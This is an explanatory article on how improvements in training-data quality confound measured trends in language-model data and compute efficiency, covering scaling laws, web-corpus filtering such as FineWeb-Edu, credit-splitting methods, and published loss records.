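# Data quality as a confound in measured trends in the data efficiency of language models

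## What data efficiency means and how better data can pass for better learning

Language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Over the past decade, the amounts of text and computation needed to train one to any given level of performance have fallen steeply. The fewer tokens (words or parts of words) a model needs to reach a given level, the more data-efficient its training.

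Part of the fall in the number of tokens models need comes from better training methods, and part comes from better text. A model trained on clear, informative pages needs fewer tokens than one trained on spam and navigation menus, even if both learn in the same way. Token counts for successive models therefore cannot, by themselves, separate better learning from better text. Statisticians call a hidden factor like data quality a confound.

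### Tokens, loss and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. Software feeds the model passages from a large body of text, the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Tokens somewhat outnumber words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens.

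The usual measure of success during pretraining is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a 1 in 20 chance would have a loss of about 3. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, but no real model reaches this because text is partly unpredictable.

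Loss takes little compute to measure and falls smoothly, but its value depends on the text it is measured on. A model trained on near-identical hotel listings would have a very low loss on similar listings but be of little use otherwise. Researchers who compare corpora therefore tend to use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions such as MMLU (exam questions) or ARC (school science). They could also measure every model's loss on a shared text that none of the models trained on, but this favours whichever corpus most resembles that text. Benchmarks can similarly favour a corpus that resembles the test.

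### Computation, and how it converts into tokens

Training computation is a matter of counting. For each token, the model's prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues add these up to six operations per parameter per token, which gives the approximation that nearly everybody in the field now uses:

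C = 6ND

C is the computation in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads, counting a token again each time the model rereads it.

Compute efficiency is how little computation, C, a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express an improvement as a compute multiplier, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) defines as the baseline's computation divided by the new method's at equal performance. If a method needs half the baseline's computation, its multiplier is 2.

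Saving tokens and saving computation are different aims that can conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, so a developer who is short of text can improve data efficiency by using more computation to train a larger model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train when text is fixed and computation is unlimited. Enlarging the model and repeating the text for more epochs (full passes over the corpus) eventually made results worse. They got much better results by increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual setting.

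An earlier and more famous result did the opposite, raising compute efficiency but lowering data efficiency. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best split of a fixed computing budget between model size and amount of text. They concluded that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, on about the same computing budget. Reaching a given performance takes less computation but more tokens with Chinchilla's proportions than with Gopher's.

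The number of tokens a compute multiplier saves depends on what happens to the size of the model. If the size stays fixed, computation C is proportional to the number of tokens D, so halving the tokens halves the computation. If the developer picks the best model size N for each compute budget, the saving is split between N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best N and the best D each grow roughly as the square root of C, so an improvement that cuts computation by a factor of m cuts both tokens and model size by a factor of only about √m.

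*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a multiplier of 12, measured in small models, for the change from a 2019 corpus to a 2025 one. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so a headline of "12 times more efficient" describes a model with about 3.5 times fewer parameters, trained on about 3.5 times fewer tokens.

The token saving depends heavily on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for tokens in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54; the last would make the saving 3.8. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.27, which would make it only about 2. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that under C = 6ND the exponents for model size and tokens must add up to one, so an error about the best model size is also an error about tokens. Later work mostly supports an exponent of 0.5. Liu and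 Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, recovered it from two independent families of models.

The square-root rule also assumes that the improvement does not change the best ratio of tokens to parameters, r. Since D = rN, the formula becomes C = 6D²/r, and so D = √(rC/6). Anything that lowers r saves more tokens than the square root alone implies. Better text may lower it, since Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, cite evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. If a new corpus gave a multiplier of 12 and also halved r, the token saving would be √24, or about 4.9. Researchers also disagree about r at large scale. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Skaling* (2026) shows that at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, beyond the range of the data, one fit gives about 380 while others give 20 to 40.

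Because small models are cheap to run, developers often train them far past the point where a larger model would have been a better use of the training budget, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls deliberate overtraining. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the compute-optimal number was roughly 200 billion, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). When developers choose a model's size to limit running costs, the fixed-size conversion applies, and a saving in training compute is the same proportional saving in tokens. However, a multiplier measured on models near the compute optimum may not hold for overtrained ones.

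### How a corpus comes out of the web

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Curation is the series of choices involved in turning this archive into text fit for training. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents its curation unusually fully and tests the steps by training otherwise identical models on the text before and after them.

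They first extracted the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies plain text, but that text keeps too many menus and stock phrases, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on text from a more careful extractor. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites, a language classifier to keep the English pages, and simple rules to remove repetitive or malformed ones. This left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web.

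The team next removed duplicates, which are common because the web is full of mirrors and templates. They compared pages by their overlapping five-word sequences and kept one page from each cluster that was at least about 75% alike. They first did this across all the snapshots at once, which cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths that had been removed, with more advertisements and more lists of keywords. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot instead, which left 20 trillion tokens.

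Further rules removed pages that looked wrong, such as those where hardly any line ends in punctuation or two-thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The thresholds came from comparing statistics of a better and a worse batch of text, then training models to see which rules helped. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, had 15 trillion tokens; according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), it has since grown to 18.5 trillion.

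The last and strictest step is a trained quality filter. A large language model scored 460,000 sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce those scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. The pages that scored 3 or more make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

### Tokens read and tokens sifted

The D in C = 6ND counts only the tokens a model trains on. It leaves out the text that was filtered out beforehand, which can be far larger. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text to select from, and their filters reduced it to 3.8 trillion. In one size class of the competition they built around it, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trains on 138 billion tokens selected from a pool of 7.85 trillion, or about one in every 57.

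D is the right count for a developer who wants to know what a training run will cost. Filtering adds a modest overhead that many later runs can share, though it is not always negligible. Running the educational classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, while training that 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,700. But D is too small for measuring how much a learner can get out of a given quantity of raw data, because the filter has already done some of the sorting of useful from useless text that the model would otherwise have to do.

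The count can also leave out other models. Developers may train a small model on text that a larger one wrote, or to copy the larger one's outputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in the field, notes that the usual accounting covers only the small model's computation, so the apparent saving depends partly on the large model's uncounted computation.

### Four things that move at once

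The number of tokens a model needs to reach a given performance depends on at least four things: the recipe (everything about training except the data), the corpus, the scale of the model and its budget, and the test that defines performance. Data efficiency is a single number only when all four are fixed, and all four vary across a historical trend.

The trouble between recipe and corpus is visible in the algebra. Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with the formula

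L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the loss that no model could avoid on that text, the middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having read too little. A, B, α and β are constants to fit. Now suppose that a better recipe makes every token worth k times as much to the model, and a better corpus makes every token worth q times as much. The last term becomes B/(kqD)^β. Only the product kq affects the loss, so an observer who sees tenfold data efficiency cannot say whether k is 10 and q is 1, or the reverse, or anything in between.

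Treating quality as a discount on quantity is a simplification, since changing the corpus also shifts E and may alter the exponents, but it has some experimental support. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) corrupted training text with measured amounts of noise and found that a formula with a quality term predicted the loss well. The effective amount of data fell less than proportionally as quality fell. However, noise is a crude stand-in for the difference between a forum argument and a textbook.

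*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the trend. It acknowledges that its model cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data on the measured fall in data requirements. Like most of the literature, its title uses "algorithmic progress" for the whole gain. Epoch AI now prefers "software progress" for the combined effect, because much of it may not be algorithmic.

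Some improvements also grow with scale, which complicates things further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, though neither design had changed. Since the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using an old one at larger and larger scales.

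Measured progress could depend on the choice of test. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3. He says their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 does vastly better on benchmarks, which he credits to a corpus that is larger and, above all, closer to what benchmarks measure. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody runs that test, but if they did, the measured progress would shrink or change sign. Millidge argues from experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence, so his example doesn't establish how much the choice of test matters.

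### Dividing the credit

Suppose that model size and the test stay fixed, and only the training recipe and the corpus vary. The invented figures below are the number of tokens, in billions, that the model needs to reach a fixed score.

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 20 |
| New recipe | 50 | 10 |

Someone who compares only the old model with the new one sees the data requirement fall from 100 to 10 and reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The other two cells show that the new recipe alone halves the requirement and the new corpus alone cuts it fivefold, which multiply to the full tenfold gain.

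Because the gains from the recipe and the corpus multiply, their logarithms add, and the credit can be divided in proportion to them. The recipe's share is log 2 / log 10, about 30%, and the corpus's share is log 5 / log 10, about 70%. The order of the changes doesn't matter, since the recipe halves the requirement on either corpus. Subtraction would be a poor way to divide the credit, because the recipe alone saves 50 billion tokens and the corpus alone saves 80 billion, but the two together save only 90 billion.

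Now change one number. Let the new recipe on the new corpus need 5 billion tokens instead of 10, perhaps because the recipe exploits some feature that only the cleaner text has. The total gain is 20-fold, and the order starts to matter:

| Order of the changes | Gain from recipe | Gain from corpus | Recipe's share | Corpus's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, then corpus | 2× (100 to 50) | 10× (50 to 5) | 23% | 77% |
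| Corpus, then recipe | 4× (20 to 5) | 5× (100 to 20) | 46% | 54% |
| Shapley average | 2.8× | 7.1× | 35% | 65% |

Both orders are correct descriptions of the same four numbers. The recipe's share doubles from one to the other.

The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. In logarithms, the recipe gets the mean of log 2 and log 4, or about 2.8-fold, and the corpus gets the mean of log 10 and log 5, or about 7.1-fold. The two still multiply to 20. Equivalently, the 20-fold gain is the product of 2 from the recipe, 5 from the corpus, and a further 2 that appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this further 2 evenly, giving √2 to the recipe and √2 to the corpus.

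Splitting the joint gain evenly is a convention. It treats the factors alike and leaves no credit unassigned, but the four numbers don't establish that half the gain belongs to each. For a reader who wants to know what the new recipe would do with the old corpus, the relevant figure is the 2, not the 2.8. The meaning of a share also depends on the quantity being divided. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes using Shapley values to apportion progress in image recognition among algorithms, computation and data. Ho and colleagues did something similar for language models, but they divided the fall in predicted perplexity (the exponential of the loss). A 30% share of that fall is a different quantity from a 30% share of the logarithm of tokens saved.

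Such interactions do occur in practice, but in most recorded cases the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold gain when they measured a set of recipe improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, but a 7.9-fold gain when they applied the same improvements together. Combining published gains that were each measured alone is therefore likely to overstate the total.

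All of this needs the full table, but estimates that rely on the published record have only two of its four cells, because developers trained old recipes on old corpora and new recipes on new ones. Millidge thinks a model of GPT-4's size trained on text like GPT-3's would have been much worse, but nobody released such a model and probably nobody trained one. He proposed filling in the missing cells by experiment. Applicants for funding on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, proposed the same and planned to follow it with a Shapley decomposition. Adding a third factor, such as scale, would raise the count to eight cells and six possible orders for changing the factors.

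## Trends estimated from models already built

Most published figures for the pace of progress come from studies of models that other people have already trained. Researchers use these models to estimate how the computation needed for a given performance has fallen over time. As Anson Ho explains in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, they need an estimate of each model's training computation, a measure of its performance and its release date. They don't need information about the text it was trained on, so if better text made later models better, that improvement appears in the results as part of the change over time.

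Two methods can turn such a record into a rate. The first is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. This requires few assumptions, but each line often includes only a handful of models. The second is to fit the whole collection with a formula that relates performance to computation and date. This can use every model, but the estimate will be wrong if the formula has the wrong form.

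### ImageNet, where the training set hardly changed

Researchers used both methods on image recognition before they turned to language. The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with its own training set of about 1.28 million images. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe how Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models in 2020 and measured how much computation newer designs needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

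The newer designs were trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, so better photographs can't explain any of the 44-fold gain.

The pace of progress that Hernandez and Brown reported depends on their choice of AlexNet's performance as the threshold. Older designs can reach a low threshold with some extra computation, which makes progress look slow, but they may be unable to reach a high one with any amount of computation, which makes progress look almost infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the reported pace could vary about tenfold with the choice of threshold.

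They used a formula instead, fitted to a collection of more than a hundred published ImageNet models. Leaving out random error, it gives a model's accuracy P as the product of two terms:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(computation)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If α_year is positive, newer models perform better with the same amount of computation, and if β_year is positive, they perform better with the same number of images.

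The fit gave 0.159 for α_year and 0.019 for β_year. The plausible range for β_year ran from −0.036 to 0.089, so it could easily be zero. If the 0.019 estimate is correct, each year of progress was worth about a third more images. The computation needed for the same accuracy halved about every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the gains mostly saved compute and hardly saved any data.

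D in this formula counts images without regard to quality, so better images and better use of images would both have raised β_year. Its low value suggests that neither had much effect. This evidence is weak because the collection was too small to estimate the constants for data precisely, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions to keep their values realistic.

Their finding is also consistent with training recipes extracting more from the same data. They cite a 2022 exercise in which Andrej Karpathy applied modern training methods to a digit-reading network from 1989. Its error rate fell by more than half with no additional data or computation.

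### The trend in language models

Language models share no common training set, so the corpus can change along with everything else. Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the formula method to text in 2024. They needed tests old enough to compare early models with recent ones, so they chose WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, and 231 of these models had all the necessary figures.

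They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D, with "effective" values that grow with the model's publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A later model thus behaves like one with more parameters and more training text. Because computation is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), the growth rate of effective computation is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective computation would double every 8 months.

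Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach the same loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in computation contributed more to performance than this reduction did.

The interval is wider than it looks because the rates compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000 times, while one of 14 months gives only 380 times and one of 5 months gives about 17 million times.

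A better corpus and a better recipe both enter the fit through β′. The factor that multiplies D is again kq, the combined effect of recipe and corpus, now assumed to grow at a steady rate.

A change of corpus could even have slowed the measured trend. WikiText and Penn Treebank both include training text. Many older models were trained only on that text, while later ones were trained on web text. A token of Wikipedia probably helps a model predict Wikipedia articles more than a token from the average web page does, but the formula counts them equally.

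Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss from the others. Some versions let the scaling exponents vary, so that the benefit of progress depends on the size of the training run. These versions predicted almost as well as the one the team chose. Whether progress multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale therefore could not be settled from the existing models, and this question later became the main point of dispute.

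### Estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year

In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho compared a set of such estimates. Including their error bars, they ranged from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold yearly fall in pretraining computation. Some individual lines gave much larger falls, such as 30,000-fold in one year, because a line fitted to very few models can be almost vertical.

Ho mostly blames the shortage of data. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and benchmarks stop being informative within a few years because models reach the top scores. He also criticizes his own 2024 formula. It depends only on the date, so it treats every laboratory as having equally good methods and text at any given moment, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

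Despite all this, Ho believes that progress is fast, partly because different approaches all give estimates of "several times per year" and partly because of individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Comparing GPT models in this way gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

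### The case for better text

A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with the changes inside the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has newer components, including a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. But Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could make the methods a million times as efficient.

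He thinks Beren Millidge made the best argument, in August 2025, that most of the gain came from data. Forecasters usually attribute to "algorithms" any gain that computation doesn't explain, and Millidge thinks better text accounts for most of it. Millidge believes only a few new methods had a large effect, while the training material changed from nearly raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Millidge's comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen3 is weaker evidence about quality than it first appears, because Qwen3 was also trained on far more text.

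Ho also points to how much companies spend on data. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Companies wouldn't spend this much on data they thought useless, but we can't tell from their spending how much computation the data saves.

Ho considers the strongest part of the case to be machine-written text and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it copied, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation. A few such savings, each more than 30-fold, would together account for much of a million-fold saving. Such figures usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model, and this one does too.

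Ho is not fully convinced that distillation and training on machine-written text account for the measured progress. Some studies in his survey tried to exclude models that used either, and they still found very fast progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues offered a rival explanation in November 2025. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023 using known improvements. The improvements they tested on small models explained a factor of less than 10. Published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested explained a further factor of less than 10, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

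They think most of the gap comes from scale-dependent improvements, such as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The effect follows from the shape of the scaling curves. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls with computation C as C^(−a) for an old design and as C^(−b) for a new one, with b larger than a. To match the new design trained with computation C, the old one needs k times as much computation, where k grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 1.35 times a, k rises by about 60% with every fourfold increase in C.

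Budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except for their growing size, would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the older LSTM design. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and shows no improvement.

They then extended their curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

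| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7× |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a log scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from data selection, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents.

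The figure of 6.5 is not a reliable upper limit on how much better text contributed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They estimated from the literature that better data gave a gain of 3-fold or less, and left this out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. The 3,360 also depends on a long extrapolation, since, as Epoch AI notes, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the target.

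The paper's first version accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement and left a factor of only about 3 unexplained. The revision doubled that remainder without any new evidence about text. The 22,000-fold estimate of total progress is no more certain. Gundlach and colleagues say that correcting for Whitfill's objection may cut it by a factor of ten, in which case the known improvements would explain more progress than occurred.

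In his survey, Ho gives both explanations a role but finds neither fully convincing. He points out that models kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training computation grew little. Better data can explain this more easily than improvements that depend on increasing computation.

### What loss on old text can register

The 22,000-fold gain is based on loss on Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text, but developers mostly choose training text to make models better at answering questions, writing code and solving problems. A corpus with more science lessons and worked exercises could raise exam scores a great deal while barely improving predictions of newspaper text.

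If so, the trend in Ho and colleagues' paper included little progress from better data. Reconstructing it from changes in architecture would then provide no evidence about trends measured with benchmarks, which are the ones Millidge's argument is about, so both sides could be right about their own measure.

After some readers took Gundlach and colleagues' result as evidence against a large role for data, one of the co-authors replied that the paper measures efficiency by loss, whose relationship to task performance is neither simple nor well understood. The paper doesn't claim that data must fill the remaining gap or try to explain improvements in capability more broadly. Its two main results are that many gains need scale and that the usual measure behaves strangely as a consequence, and both would hold regardless of what fills the gap.

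Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to reconcile these findings. He accepts the scale-dependence argument and regards the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact of the method. Apart from the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and text, he thinks better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats better data separately and expects its effects to show more in benchmarks and practical uses than in loss.

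To check his account he used nanochat, a small language model that Karpathy built. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
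| Better text | 8× |

Cheaper hardware and better use of it lower the price of each calculation but not the number of calculations. Excluding these two factors leaves a 40-fold saving in computation, and better training text accounts for 56% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. A large effect from better text is plausible because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu.

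The 8, the 5 and the 2.5 are all guesses, though. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, chose plausible numbers that multiplied to the right total, so if one is too high, another must be too low. If learning algorithms had contributed a factor of 10 instead of 5, better text would have contributed a factor of 4, and its share of the 40-fold saving would drop to 38%. Patel and Han have since measured such a split directly, and data also contributed more than recipes in their experiments.

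### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside researchers had to piece together the estimates above from scattered publications. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released part of its internal record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

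GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a recent model has reached about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a fixed scaling law, the absolute falls should instead get smaller, because each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss.

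The chart plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same points plotted against training computation. Without that plot, readers can't distinguish more efficient training from larger training runs, a more basic distinction than that between recipe and corpus.

Using a fixed test text does not control for differences in the corpus either, because it favours models whose training text resembles it. Suppose a developer raises the share of code in a corpus from 10% to 30% but keeps the recipe, the total number of tokens and the amount of computation the same. The model then trains on three times as much code. If only code helped it predict code, and the part of the loss due to limited data followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3, that part would shrink by 28%. This would look like better learning on a chart of loss on code, even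 though loss on novels might have risen.

Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still produce gains. Critics of OpenAI's chart raised the same factor as an objection, because recent models are trained with more emphasis on code.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence that the choice of test text matters little. In November 2026 he measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix of text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main results hardly depended on which he used.

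That makes it less likely that a chart of loss on code is badly misleading, at least for open models. But it doesn't show that recipes produced the gains, because a developer can improve both the code and the web pages in a corpus, and loss would then fall on both.

The bend in early 2026 may also have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered an explanation based on public information. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. Several larger training runs followed, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

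The shape of the record fits this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about as large as the total drop on METR's first line for the years up to February 2026. If the later fall was partly catching up, the average over the whole record, roughly 0.06 a year (from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026), is a better guide to the underlying pace. But two years of delayed research could include two years of better data curation, so we can't tell from this explanation how much of the fall was due to data.

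Measurement could also account for some of the bend. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it, and that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. He also says the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so a token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If tokens became 5% longer, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. This would make the flat part of the curve look too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep part unless the tokenizer changed again.

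Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend like the one in loss. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, which loss on single tokens wouldn't capture. A change that mainly helped models predict OpenAI's code would also produce such a mismatch.

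Anthropic's own curve, released on December 4, also slopes downwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Pretraining loss therefore misses any capability gained in that stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

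Ivanov estimated the size of this omission for open models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Some of that rise may come from better data, since developers also pay for expert-written examples and practice tasks that are used in later stages of training and so don't affect pretraining loss.

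## Experiments that change only the filter

Researchers who study published models can only infer the effect of better text from gains that nothing else explains. They can measure the effect directly with a data ablation, in which they train two models with the same recipe on the same number of tokens and change only the corpus. If one model scores higher, the difference is due to either the text or chance.

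An ablation that changes only the filter compares both corpora under one recipe, which fills one row of the two-by-two table of recipes and corpora. It measures how much the better corpus helps under that recipe, without extrapolating from old models. It can't give the corpus's share of historical progress, because that also depends on the results under the other recipe.

Penedo and colleagues used ablations to design both FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens to compare individual filters and on 350 billion to confirm the main results. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained two models on each version of the corpus, with different random starting values and different random samples of the text, and averaged the scores. In total, they trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours on H100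 graphics processors.

### FineWeb-Edu

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, graded sample pages for FineWeb-Edu by adding up points. A page earned its first point if it contained some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contained advertisements. It earned a third if it was coherent and introduced key ideas from a school curriculum, and a fourth if it resembled a textbook chapter or a tutorial. The instructions specified primary and middle-school level so that the model wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

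The smaller classifier that learned these grades used an existing program to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear formula to predict the grade from those numbers. The team fitted the formula to 410,000 graded pages and tested it on another 50,000. For the decision that mattered, whether a page deserved at least 3 points, it had an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high only if most selected pages deserve selection and most deserving pages are selected. The classifier therefore imitates Llama's grades fairly well, but only the ablation could show whether pages with high grades make better training text.

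The filter removed 91% of FineWeb's tokens. After 350 billion tokens of training, the model scored 33% on MMLU without the filter and 37% with it. On ARC, it scored 46% without the filter and 57% with it. Guessing gives about 25% on both tests, so the filter raised the model's margin over guessing by about half on each. The average score across all the benchmarks improved by only about 2%.

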